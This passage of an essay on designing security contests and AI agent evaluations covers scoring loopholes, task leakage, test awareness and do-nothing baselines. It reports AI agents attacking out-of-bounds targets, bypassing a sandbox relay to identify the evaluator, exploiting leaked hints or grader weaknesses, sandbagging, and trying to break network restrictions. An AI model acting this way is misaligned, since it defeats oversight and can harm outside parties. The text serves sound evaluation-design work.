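The statistical test also treats all 46 deployments as independent, although the two sides in a match faced the same machine. Both sides patched something in nine matches and neither did in seven, which suggests that the machine mattered a great deal. For the difference between patching and gaining access, the paper reports a p-value of 0.019, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real one. A paired analysis, which compares the two counts within each match, weakens the result, although the paper says it would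 only strengthen it. Using the paper's table, the p-value rises to about 0.03 with a paired t-test and about 0.05 with an exact permutation test. Patching was still probably easier than breaking in. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, cites a similar finding from another benchmark, BountyBench, where leading agents were notably better at patching flaws than at exploiting them.

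Using the same model on both sides makes it harder to apply the numbers elsewhere. Against a stronger attacker, the same defender would probably score below 15.2% on the strictest measure. The matches also weren't fully autonomous, because humans sometimes stepped in to redirect the agents. The paper ends by urging defenders to adopt agent software made by Alias Robotics, where two of the authors work. That is a reason for caution about the paper's broader claims, though its finding about availability doesn't favor the product.

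Defending agents can also test their own patches. In *RvB* (2026), a study that repeatedly pits attacking and defending agents against each other, the defender restarts the service after each patch and checks that it is available and that the attack no longer works. If the repair fails, the defender gets up to three more tries. These tests should prevent some careless damage, but an agent that overlooked a feature when writing a patch may overlook it again when testing, so the evaluator still needs separate checks.

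### Harmless tasks in tests of AI safeguards

The same rule applies to safeguards for AI systems. A chatbot that refuses every request will never give away a secret, and a monitor that flags every action will catch every act of sabotage. If a test contains only attacks, both get perfect scores. A test should therefore also include harmless tasks, and a safeguard that blocks them all should score close to zero. The test should also record how much the safeguard adds to the time and cost of each harmless task, since people may switch off a safeguard that is too slow.

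In Security Arena, a competition held in March and April 2026, teams built attackers and defenders around the same language model, and the defenders had to resist attempts to manipulate them. In separate tests, the organizers gave the defenders ordinary requests, and another language model judged whether each response answered the question and was helpful. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) reports 9,171 of these evaluations. The median team's pass rate was 96.6% with a single attempt, and two retries raised it to 99.1%.

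A team's success on harmless tasks barely correlated with how often attacks on it succeeded. The best defenders generally did no worse on these tasks than other teams, which suggests that their security didn't come from refusing ordinary requests. A few teams did have trouble with the harmless tasks, however. The next table compares two teams with the organizers' baseline defender and an imaginary one that refuses everything. The last two columns show the share of attacks resisted multiplied by the share of harmless tasks passed.

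| Defender | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks, first attempt | Harmless tasks, up to three attempts | Product, first attempt | Product, up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T12 | 8.5% | 97.8% | 100% | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| T02 | 18.3% | 70.8% | 89.6% | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Organizers' baseline | 29.6% | 97.1% | 99.6% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Refuses everything (invented) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

T02 did clearly better than the baseline when judged on attacks alone. When harmless tasks were also counted, it did worse on first attempts and slightly better with retries. The first-attempt figure seems fairer because each retry used a new question on the same topic, and a customer who doesn't get an answer usually still wants the original question answered.

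These products are only a rough guide. The harmless tasks came from the ten scenarios that teams had practiced on, while the attacks used 21 others. It's also unclear from the records whether each team entered the same version of its defender in both tests, and Jain and colleagues didn't record which model judged the answers.

Crashes raise a similar problem. The live competition counted a crashed defender as a win for the attacker, but the paper's main results leave out all 838 battles in which the defender crashed, timed out or returned an error. By that count, team T10 had the best defender, with 5.7% of attacks succeeding. But about half of T10's battles were left out, and counting them as losses would raise its figure to about 53%, the worst in the competition. Leaving them out makes sense if the organizers' equipment was at fault. If T10's own software crashed, the main results rank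 a defender that was down half the time as the most secure. T10 passed 96.7% of its harmless tasks on the first attempt, so those tests didn't reveal the problem. Mixing harmless tasks in with the attacks, on the same version of the defender, would have made it easier to tell how usable T10 was during the battles.

The number of harmless tasks also matters. In a separate experiment, Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defenders' instructions telling them to distrust late additions that contradicted the original material. Successful attacks fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. To see whether the paragraph made the models less useful, the researchers collected 30 responses to harmless requests with it and 30 without. The judge rated 23 helpful with the paragraph and 22 without. That is reassuring, but samples this small could hide a noticeable drop in helpfulness.

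Easy harmless tasks can also make a crude safeguard look good. DEF CON's 2017 contest had a service called Rubix that turned 54 Rubik's cube instructions into shellcode, short machine code of the kind attackers inject into programs. Genovese explains that the availability checks expected shellcode to work, so a team that blocked all of it would have failed them. Defenders had to separate harmless shellcode from the "evil" kind while attackers kept rewriting theirs to get through. An AI safeguard must make a similar distinction when a security engineer asks the AI to explain an attack on the engineer's own server. If the harmless half of a test consists of recipes and travel plans, a safeguard that refuses every question about hacking will still pass that half.

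## Deciding what to publish and what to keep secret

A defender that can recognize the checker's requests can answer those and ignore everyone else's, so functional tests need some secrecy. But organizers who hide too much leave contestants guessing at what they are supposed to do. Experience from the iCTF and the Cyber Grand Challenge favors publishing the scoring rule, hiding the checks (the specific requests the checker will make), and keeping the tasks secret until play begins.

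### How the iCTF hides its checks

Vigna and colleagues wanted teams to repair flaws, and to gain nothing by tampering with the flag or singling out the checker. Each iCTF service keeps its secrets in records with three parts: a flag identifier, an access token and the flag. In the social network described earlier, the identifier is a username, the token is that user's password, and the flag is their status message. The organizers tell teams what serves as the identifier, so that attackers can specify which record to steal, but keep the tokens secret.

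At regular intervals, the checker plants a new flag in a new record and later reads it back. If a team replaces the flag with a worthless string to mislead attackers, the checker gets the wrong string too and marks the service as "non-functional". Planting a new flag each time also lets the organizers tell a new theft from an old one.

A team that knew the current flag could leave the flaw in place and watch its network traffic for that string. To prevent this, each service stores many flags, only one of which is active at a time. The checker also plants and reads dummy flags, which the team can't tell from the active one. If the team blocks every message that contains a flag, it also blocks legitimate users and fails the functional test.

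Teams could also recognize the checker by its behavior. If nobody else ever posted or read a status message, the checker's requests to do so would stand out, so it hides them among dummy requests of the same kind and requests that use the service's other features. It also waits for random periods between requests, because a team could otherwise recognize its timing. But it must always finish planting a flag before trying to read it, or a healthy service would fail the check.

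A team also can't identify the checker by its network address, because the checker's connections appear to come from other teams and the apparent source keeps changing. The team therefore can't open its service to the checker alone, and if it blocks its rivals' addresses, it blocks the checker too.

The teams know from the start that a checker exists and roughly what it tests. They don't know which requests come from it, so they have to treat every request as if it might be the checker's.

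### The hidden metric in the Cyber Grand Challenge

The designers of the Cyber Grand Challenge kept part of the rule secret. They never told teams that they measured a patched program's processor time only in cycles spent running the program's own code, excluding the operating system's work on its behalf. Teams could work this out from the results of submitting programs to practice events before the qualifier and to a "sparring partner" before the final.

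According to Price and colleagues, the secrecy was partly meant to stop teams from gaming the score. But it left too much ambiguity, and some teams trying to satisfy the measure modeled it incorrectly. It also didn't stop teams looking for ways to game the score, because practice runs still let them discover the removable padding in the original programs.

The organizers could have announced that they would count these cycles over a set of functional tests, while keeping the test inputs secret. A team that knew this could have improved its score by making its programs faster, which is what the organizers wanted. New inputs were easy to produce because each program already had its own test generator.

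Clear rules matter for AI agents too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, describes an AISI test that gave the model difficult hacking tasks in a simulation. When the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was in bounds, the model attacked outside targets or took similar unsanctioned steps in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. An evaluator measuring hacking skill should use the clearer instructions.

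Tests of an agent's inclinations are different, because the evaluator may want to know what the agent does when no rule covers the situation. OpenAI, for example, planted a second flag on a server outside the assigned target to see whether models would go after it, and telling them about the trap would have ruined the test.

Hidden details can also leak through carelessness. In another OpenAI test, models had to say which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The instructions didn't reveal that exactly one protein was always correct. Some interim versions of the model worked this out from a variable name in the test environment that contained "single_true". This was one reason OpenAI retired the test.

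### Why a task can be used only once

Teams often publish their solutions after a contest, so later teams that face the same service can look them up. Vigna and colleagues built a repository of services for other organizers, but they recommend writing new ones for any contest that has to be fair. They think reuse is acceptable where instructors can rely on a "do not peek" policy, such as in a company training exercise. When teams host their own machines, the organizers send out encrypted copies in advance and release the key at the start, so nobody can study the services early.

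A "do not peek" policy doesn't work for a language model that may have read the solutions in training. OpenAI ran into this problem with ExploitBench, a test built from 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each vulnerability, the model receives the vulnerable source code, a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and has to develop an attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

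OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites "contamination concerns" as the reason for building a second version from 20 vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the scores on both versions for the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | ExploitBench | June–August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 41 | 20 |
| What the score measures | Progress toward a full attack, combined over five attempts | Rate of full attacks |
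| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

Sol's 5.5% is too low, because the test cut it off after 300 turns. With fewer limits it scored 11.5%.

### Leakage or difficulty?

One ExploitBench task provides direct evidence of leakage. Astra failed to develop an attack on the assigned 2023 flaw, then recalled a 2024 flaw also present in the old software and used it to take control. Remembering old flaws is a useful skill against systems that nobody has updated, but it is weak evidence of how well a model can attack a flaw it has never seen. OpenAI concedes that the 100% may be inflated.

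The scoring also changed. A perfect score on the original ExploitBench means that Astra achieved a full attack on every vulnerability at least once in five attempts. The newer score appears to be an average over repeated attempts, since 39.0% of 20 vulnerabilities is 7.8, which is not a whole number. If each attempt had an independent 39% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 92% of the time (1 − 0.61⁵). On that assumption, the change in scoring alone would explain most of the gap.

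However, attempts are rarely independent, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. In OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 96% within four. If attempts on the newer vulnerabilities are similarly related, Astra would still be far below 100% after five attempts.

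The newer tasks may also be harder. They include attacks on official releases of Chrome, while the original ExploitBench uses only the JavaScript engine, not a complete browser. OpenAI adds that some of the newer flaws may be impossible to turn into a full attack under the test's conditions, so a score of 100% may be impossible.

Unfamiliar material doesn't always lower scores. SRE-Bench uses privately developed programs that should not appear in any training data, and Astra solved 88.0% of the benchmark's tasks on the first attempt. On the newer ExploitBench, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown vulnerabilities, so it is clearly not relying on memory alone.

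*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, reports a result closer to the lower score. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) on current software and hardware with no planted flaws, while Sol solved 34 (15%). The similarity to 39.0% is probably a coincidence, since the tasks are quite different. The results also show that difficulty is hard to judge in advance. Astra solved 39% of the challenges labeled "Hard" but only 30% of those labeled "Medium", and Sol did about equally well on "Easy", "Medium" and "Hard". An evaluator therefore can't rule out a difference in difficulty between old and new tasks just by asking experts to match them.

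Leakage probably explains part of the gap between 100% and 39.0%, but the published figures don't show how much. Scoring both sets by the same rule and sorting the results by the date each flaw became public would help answer this. A sudden drop at the model's knowledge cutoff would point to leakage, while a gradual decline would suggest that newer software is harder to attack. In either case, the lower score better predicts how a model will do against newly disclosed flaws.

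New tasks are expensive to create and become outdated, because the training data for next year's models may include descriptions of this summer's flaws. Replacing the tasks every few months also makes progress hard to measure, since each new set may be easier or harder than the last. Evaluators can compare the sets by running an older model on each one, as OpenAI did with Sol.

### Agents that recognize a test

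An agent can recognize a test even when the tasks are new. Players at DEF CON know they are in a contest, and this does no harm because they want to win. Evaluators often want to know how an agent would behave in ordinary use, but an agent that recognizes a test might behave better than usual. It might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

In April 2026, AISI published *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* Researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit its access to outside systems. They told it to learn whatever it could about how and why they had deployed it. The agent identified AISI from domain names in the network settings and security certificates, and inferred an employee's full name from a username in another setting. A single request returned the names of more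 than a thousand customized models, which the agent used to put together an accurate timeline of AISI's research.

The researchers tried to close these gaps after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to get the same information. When they added a relay to hide AISI's internal addresses, the agent bypassed it, connected directly to outside services and read the institute's name from their certificates. It also concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. The researchers had asked the agent to investigate, so the experiment shows what an agent can discover but not how often one would look unprompted.

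One way to measure whether a model recognizes evaluations is to ask it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) shows a model 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, then asks which kind each one is. The baseline is 55%, the score of a model that always answers "evaluation". This method tests whether a model can tell the difference when prompted, but the model may never consider the question while working.

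Other researchers count how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested, and the results vary widely. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found a rate below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found a rate of 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehavior in those tests were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

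A model may detect that it is being tested without showing this in its responses. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a pattern in the internal activity of six open models that would separate test questions from real users' messages. Given one of each, the best pattern in every model identified the test question more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of test awareness, and the pattern was a poor predictor of which responses did show it. The pattern may also partly reflect the differences in style between test questions and users' messages.

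### Whether recognition changes behavior

The evidence is mixed on whether recognizing a test changes how models behave. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models act much the same whether or not they mention a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that Abdelnabi and Salem changed how often models complied with harmful requests by directly altering the internal activity associated with recognizing a test.

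These findings may be compatible. If models often recognize a test without saying so, both the runs that mention the test and the runs that don't will include aware models, so comparing the two groups could hide a real effect.

The same problem limits a check that OpenAI ran on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks, with another model simulating the responses of the software tools. Astra had 53% fewer serious violations than Sol, but it also mentioned more often that it was being tested, in 9.6% of cases compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer violations. This suggests that the awareness the models stated doesn't explain the difference, but they may also have recognized tests without mentioning it.

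Recognizing a test can also make an agent behave worse. In AISI's simulated hacking tasks, Astra often considered that its surroundings might not be real, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only because it knew they were fake, the attacks would be weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking out-of-bounds actions. An agent could therefore cause real harm even when it believes it is in a test.

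### What disguise can achieve

Everyone in the iCTF knows it is a game, but the competition disguises individual requests. This works because the checks are mixed with plenty of other traffic and a team that guesses wrong loses points. An agent alone in a sandbox has no such traffic around it. AISI warns that removing identifying details may not help, since an empty environment can itself suggest a test. Evaluators would do better to copy the iCTF's dummy requests and add ordinary activity.

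OpenAI's replayed coding tasks are a step in this direction, because they begin with real work. When another model saw the real and simulated versions side by side, it mistook the simulation for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the simulations. The mix of models in the original sessions did so 0.76% of the time, so even real work occasionally looks like a test.

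Evaluators can't count on an agent never suspecting a test, and an agent may suspect one without saying so. A more realistic goal is to make suspicion useless, as the iCTF does, by mixing tests into ordinary work so that the agent can't tell them apart. This makes it harder for an agent to behave well only when someone is checking. It doesn't help with leaked tasks, because an agent that remembers the solution can use it whether or not it recognizes the test.

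## Looking for cheap ways to win before the contestants do

Disguising a test doesn't help if the scoring rule rewards something useless. Contestants tend to find such weaknesses fast because so many of them are looking. Genovese showed on a slide that what takes one tester ten hours would take 20 teams half an hour and 1,000 teams 36 seconds. Real teams don't divide up the search that neatly, but an evaluator who runs an AI agent thousands of times has the same problem, so it is better to search for weaknesses in the scoring before running the test.

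### Imagined contestants

The designers of the Cyber Grand Challenge looked for easy ways to win by imagining teams with different strategies. Price and colleagues recommend imagining a team that does nothing, one that only defends, one that only attacks, and others that play a balanced or random game. The designers worked out what such teams would score and changed the rule if a useless strategy did well.

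DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016) includes a December 2013 draft of the qualifier's scoring rule, in which security, the term for defense, could not fall below 1. A machine that returned a program unchanged would have scored at least 1. A machine that attacked successfully but repaired nothing would have scored 2, as much as one that patched perfectly and never attacked. The version adopted in March 2014 set security to zero unless the patch stopped at least one reference attack, so a machine that repaired nothing would score zero whether or not it attacked.

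The method is harder to apply when contestants attack each other, because the score for doing nothing then depends on how good the rivals are. fuzyll's data from the final make it possible to compare an idle machine with an imagined perfect defender. There were 1,422 chances to score, counting each service once for every round it was in play. A rival's attack worked in 259 of them, and an idle machine would have lost 100 points each time. A machine that patched all 82 services flawlessly before any attack would have saved those 25,900 points but lost 16,400 to downtime while replacing the services. It would have finished with 268,000 points, only 3.7% more than the 258,500 for doing nothing.

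Patching everything in advance scores better than doing nothing only if rivals would otherwise break into the average service in more than two rounds. The actual average was 3.2 rounds. The designers couldn't have known this number beforehand, but they could have scored their imagined contestants against weak, middling and strong rivals. Their published example for the final has only one opponent, which does nothing.

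### Fake teams

The qualifier was online and open to many teams, so one group could have registered dozens. DARPA describes four schemes the designers considered, three of which involve fake teams.

If the rule had rewarded each machine for the share of submitted attacks it stopped, a dishonest team could have registered nine fake teams and had each submit an attack containing a secret string. Its own patch would then block any input containing that string. If one honest team also submitted an attack, the patch would stop nine of the ten attacks without repairing anything. Under the adopted rule, this patch earns nothing because it doesn't stop a reference attack.

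Fake teams could also have submitted "patched" programs with secret flaws for their owner to break into. To prevent this, the designers gave a machine credit for an attack only if it worked on the original program. They also rejected a suggestion to add contestants' attacks to the reference set, since fake teams could have filled it with attacks their owner already knew how to stop. In the remaining scheme, which needed no fake teams, a machine could submit thousands of variations on one attack and claim credit for each. Deciding which variations exploited different flaws would have required human judgment, so the organizers accepted only one attack per program.

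Keeping contestants' attacks out of the reference set had a drawback. Some programs in the first practice event contained flaws that no reference attack exploited. A machine that fixed only such a flaw got zero for security, even though it had done what DARPA wanted. The organizers changed their procedures before the second practice event.

A tournament between AI agents is vulnerable to the same schemes if one developer can enter several agents. Copies of an agent may carry them out without the developer's help, since agents have already cooperated during an evaluation that was supposed to keep them apart. Reference attacks help here too, because no contestant controls them.

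### Attacks that cost nothing

In the final, a machine could launch up to ten attacks per round on each rival's copy of each service, and it lost nothing if they failed. According to Price and colleagues, a few teams therefore attacked even when they had no working attack. One machine guessed at the contents of the protected page of memory, and one of its guesses was right.

That was lucky, because if the page had the usual 4,096 bytes, a random four-byte guess would match some part of it about once in a million tries. A machine that guessed at every opportunity would have made about 85,000 guesses during the final, with an 8% chance of at least one success. A single hit gained the attacker about 33 points and lost the victim about 100, while most teams finished with around 250,000.

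The failed attacks may have mattered more as noise, since they gave the victim extra traffic to filter and analyze and could provide cover for real attacks. At least twice, the guessing machine also set itself back by replacing a working attack with a guess that failed.

An eight-byte secret would have made guessing hopeless but wouldn't have reduced the noise. The organizers would have had to allow fewer attacks or penalize failed ones to do that.

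### Wrong submissions in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA did penalize errors in a later contest for machines, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), whose final was in 2025. Seven teams built systems that used language models to find and patch flaws in real open-source software. Under AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the organizers multiplied a team's points on each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of its submissions that were correct.

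| Correct submissions | Points kept |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 93.8% |
| 40% | 87.0% |
| 20% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 34.4% |
| 1% | 3.9% |

The organizers wanted to deter brute force without punishing ordinary trial and error. A patch that failed the functional tests didn't count as an error, because developers often revise a patch after a failed test. Extra proofs of the same flaw weren't errors either, but only the last one scored, and its value fell toward half as the deadline approached. *SoK*, a study of the competition by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), reports that these rules mattered for a system called Lacrosse, whose only output after its main scheduling computer crashed was more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

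The penalty for wrong submissions is smaller than it looks. Suppose a system has made four correct submissions of equal value and no errors. A wrong fifth submission lowers its total by 0.16%, while a correct one raises it by 25%, so a guess is worthwhile if it has even a 0.6% chance of being right. After four correct and four wrong submissions, a guess needs about an 11% chance. The threshold never rises much above that, because a system with many errors has few points left to lose. If a system has no correct submissions, a wrong guess hurts its score only if it makes a correct one later.

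Even this mild penalty affected the ranking. The team Theori lost 16.3 points for errors and finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Without the penalties, it would have finished second. Only 31.7% of its patches and 61.8% of its proofs were correct. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the errors came in bursts on a few challenges, which they attribute to an aggressive strategy. That strategy may still have gained Theori more points than it lost, if some of the risky submissions scored.

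Several teams had designed their systems with the penalty in mind. Three systems could write a patch without first proving that the flaw existed, and all three held such patches back. Theori's system waited at least 45 minutes and also took into account how well its earlier patches had done. Lacrosse submitted its unproven patches 30 minutes before the deadline.

AIxCC was much stricter about one kind of claim. A system could earn up to 4 extra points by correctly stating that a particular patch fixed the flaw shown by a particular proof. A mismatch could lose as many, so a system gained on average only if it was more likely to be right than wrong. Teams mostly submitted pairs that their systems had produced together. Of 99 such claims, including some that also involved a security report, 91 were correct. Only one of the eight failures was a mismatch, and the other seven contained patches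 that didn't work.

Another task would have benefited if the organizers had imagined a contestant looking for an easy way to score. They sent out 13 security alerts, and the systems had to say whether each was valid. Eight were, so a system that always answered "valid" would have been right 8 times. Two systems that judged the alerts with a language model did only slightly better, with 9 and 10 right answers.

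A penalty for errors makes sense if the test is meant to show how useful an agent would be to busy programmers, who have to read everything it submits. It is less suitable for measuring what an agent can do, because two equally skilled agents will score differently if one is more willing to guess. To measure skill, it is better to limit the number of submissions and report errors separately.

### Endless loops

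The Cyber Grand Challenge's organizers limited the number of attacks partly to stop teams from knocking out a service by flooding it with traffic. One team got around that limit with the endless loops described earlier, which used up processor time that all of the victim's services shared.

DARPA cut off every program after 15 seconds, so the loops couldn't run forever. But ten attacks on one service could still take up 150 seconds of processor time in a round that might last only 240. Price and colleagues did not measure whether this changed anyone's score. They think the strategy had merit, because at least two teams badly slowed their own services by installing faulty patches.

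Six weeks before the final, a team had complained to DARPA about a similar problem. Overloading the device that filtered the team's network traffic had slowed every service on its host, so the team asked for a separate virtual device for each service. DARPA refused, arguing that real defenders also have to share limited resources. That is a fair argument for realism, but sharing the device made availability a worse measure of each individual patch. The organizers could have separated the services or stopped the victim's program as soon as an attack scored.

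### Decoys and back doors

Under consensus evaluation, every team could inspect its rivals' patched programs. Price and colleagues expected this to help teams find mistakes in each other's patches, but they found no case where a team exploited such a mistake. Instead, some teams planted flaws on purpose.

One team added a decoy flaw to most of its patched programs. The flaw was easy to exploit in common analysis tools but unreachable on the competition's hardware, because the program first ran an instruction that identifies the processor and used the result to decide whether to run the flawed code. Several rivals built attacks on the decoy, and all of them failed. Each rival lost a chance to launch a better attack, if it had one.

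Several teams also added back doors, hidden flaws that only their creators knew how to use, to make it dangerous for rivals to copy their patches instead of writing their own. Before the final, DARPA had confirmed to one team that rivals could reuse parts of its programs. No machine installed a rival's back-doored program in the final, so no team got to use its back door.

Human players may have been less careful. At DEF CON's own contest in 2016, which also let teams see each other's patches, a player asked why his team was losing points, and Genovese recalls telling him that someone was attacking the service. The player objected that his team was running the same programs as the winning team. A back door in those programs would explain the lost points, but so would an ordinary flaw that the winners had missed.

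The Cyber Grand Challenge had no remedy for decoys or back doors, although its organizers had expected back doors. AIxCC banned patches that added new functions or were meant to score without fixing a flaw. Anyone testing AI agents that write patches should look for back doors even if the rules forbid them. Functional tests won't reveal a flaw that only its author knows how to trigger, so someone has to examine what the agent changed.

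### Which tricks took skill

Registering fake teams and guessing four bytes take no skill in attack or defense. The other tricks are harder to classify. An endless loop was easy to write, and its benefit depended on how the organizers had arranged the services. But to start one, a team first had to take control of a rival's program, which was what the contest was about. Real attackers also disrupt systems they have broken into.

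Building the decoy required a good understanding of how analysis tools differ from real hardware. Defenders of real networks also use decoys, so this one was arguably more than a scoring trick. But it repaired nothing, so a high security score earned this way would be weak evidence that a machine can patch. A back door shows skill at hiding flaws and protects a team's work from copying during a contest, but it would be sabotage in a company's product.

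One way to separate acceptable tricks from unacceptable ones is to ask whether they would still be useful without a scoreboard. Loops and decoys would be, but fake teams would not. Deleting the padding from the Cyber Grand Challenge's programs is a borderline case, because removing useless code is good engineering, but that code was there only because of the scoring.

This question doesn't settle every case, because the answer also depends on what the test is for. AIxCC prohibited teams from comparing a challenge's code with the public original to spot what the organizers had changed. This is a useful skill that security researchers use all the time, but in the contest it would have led straight to the planted flaws, and the organizers wanted to know whether a system could find flaws by understanding the code. They also set a general ban on exploiting the scoring algorithm, but admitted that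 they couldn't rule out loopholes.

Genovese distinguishes players who "hack the right thing the wrong way" from those who "hack the wrong thing". For both, he recommends restricting players more. Closing a loophole is also more reliable than asking an AI agent not to use it, but the evaluator must first decide whether using the loophole is part of the skill being tested.

### Running useless agents on an AI evaluation

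Evaluators can go further than the designers of the Cyber Grand Challenge by running the contestants they imagine. Before using a test, they should run an agent that does nothing, a defender that blocks everything, and an attacker that submits guesses. All three can be short scripts that need no language model. If one scores well, the evaluators should change the test or at least publish that score next to the real results.

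Researchers have already run do-nothing agents on several published benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Study | Score for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* | 38% |
| τ-bench, retail tasks | *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* | 6.0% |
| τ-bench, retail tasks | *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* | 4.3% (5 of 115) |
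| MultiVerse | *MultiVerse* (2026) | 0% (0 of 397) |

On the airline tasks, an agent that did nothing scored higher than one based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, which scored 35%. The GPT-4o agent presumably completed some tasks that required changes to the database, which an agent that does nothing can't do, and failed some where the right answer was to change nothing. A single success rate doesn't show this difference. To pass a task where nothing should change, an agent should have to look up the booking and explain why it can't make the requested change.

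MultiVerse, a test of how well agents carry out tasks with software tools, included a do-nothing agent that sent one fixed, uninformative reply and used no tools. It failed every task, for a score of zero, and must have cost almost nothing to run.

The blocking defender should refuse all connections in one run and remove features in another. In AIxCC's example of removing features, a program releases the same memory twice, and the patch deletes every instruction that releases memory. The flaw is gone, and the program may pass a short functional test, but its memory use will keep growing as it runs. If such a patch passes, the functional tests need to run longer.

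The guessing attacker should submit common answers, random strings and, where the format allows, a list of every possible answer. Such a list can fool a checker that only looks for the right answer somewhere in the text. Guessing can also work on programming tasks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* mentions relu, a function that returns zero for every negative number. If the test inputs are all negative, a program that always returns zero will pass.

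Giving the checker some runs with a known result also helps. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes doing this with τ-bench. A recorded run that had passed got full marks again. It got zero after the researchers corrupted one of its changes to the database, as did a run with a wrong answer. The checker scored all of these correctly, yet an empty run still passed five tasks, so an evaluator needs to test with empty runs as well as runs like these.

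Running useless agents won't reveal every shortcut. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of the jobs, but not by doing nothing. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found 24 tasks in a benchmark called AutoLab that agents could pass by a shortcut. In 19 of them, the shortcut existed because agents could reach hidden information or because the grading process had a weakness. Several of the agents tested still solved such tasks without the shortcut.

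The shortcuts should be removed despite that honesty, because the next agent may take them. After running the three simple scripts, an evaluator should therefore tell a capable agent to get the highest score it can without doing the task. The agent should run in an isolated copy of the test, because it may attack the grading software. The evaluator should repeat the whole procedure whenever the tasks, the checker or the scoring rule change, since even a repair can create a new shortcut.

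## Making tasks solvable and keeping agents inside the test

Closing a shortcut sometimes makes a task unsolvable. Competition players waste an evening on such a task, but an AI agent may keep looking for a way through long after a person would have given up. In 2026, agents in evaluations run by AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real companies or people while trying to finish their tasks.

### Proving that a task works

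Vigna and colleagues recommend that organizers write an attack for each flaw they plant and check that it works. In their social network, the attack script has to read a status message without the password, while the checker's login script reads it with the password. If the attack fails on a service where the login script works, the planted flaw may be useless. If only the login script fails, the checker will report healthy services as broken.

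*Shell We Play A Game?*, by Trickel, Disperati and colleagues, describes later iCTF software that runs the checker's scripts on every team's machine before the game and rebuilds any machine that fails. In a rehearsal with 250 teams, all the machines passed, but the checker then reported most services as down because it had too little processing power to finish the 8,800 or so scripts it had to run each round. An evaluator who plans to launch a thousand agents at once should rehearse at that scale.

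Organizers also have to keep a flaw in one service from exposing the others. Each iCTF service runs under its own user account and can open only the files it needs. If ten services shared an account, a team that broke into the easiest one could read all ten flags and score on every service with a single attack.

Competition tasks are usually puzzles with known solutions (*ExploitBench*, 2026), but tasks made from real bugs may have none. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) turned real flaws into 898 tasks in which the agent receives an input that triggers a flaw and has to develop it into an attack that runs unauthorized code. Some flaws can crash a program without letting anyone take it over, and only some of the tasks come with a known attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, includes an estimate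 that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve with the assigned flaw.

The best model in Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 tasks, or 17.5% of the total. If the estimate of how many tasks are solvable is right, it solved 25–29% of the solvable ones.

OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. If at least 30% are impossible, as estimated, models must have received credit for solving about 70 impossible tasks. Either the estimate is too high or models captured some flags in an unintended way. OpenAI's setup could have missed this, because according to METR it didn't check which flaw an agent had used.

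If nobody has solved a task, it is better to score it separately than to drop it, because it may just be hard, and hard tasks are the best way to tell the strongest models apart. An evaluator could also let agents answer that a task is impossible, and penalize them for saying so about a task that has a known solution.

The reference attack should run from the agent's position, with the same tools and network access. In May 2026, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that required files from the internet, but a restriction that kept the agent from reaching them made the task impossible. The agent tried to break through the restriction.

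### Unintended solutions and forbidden ones

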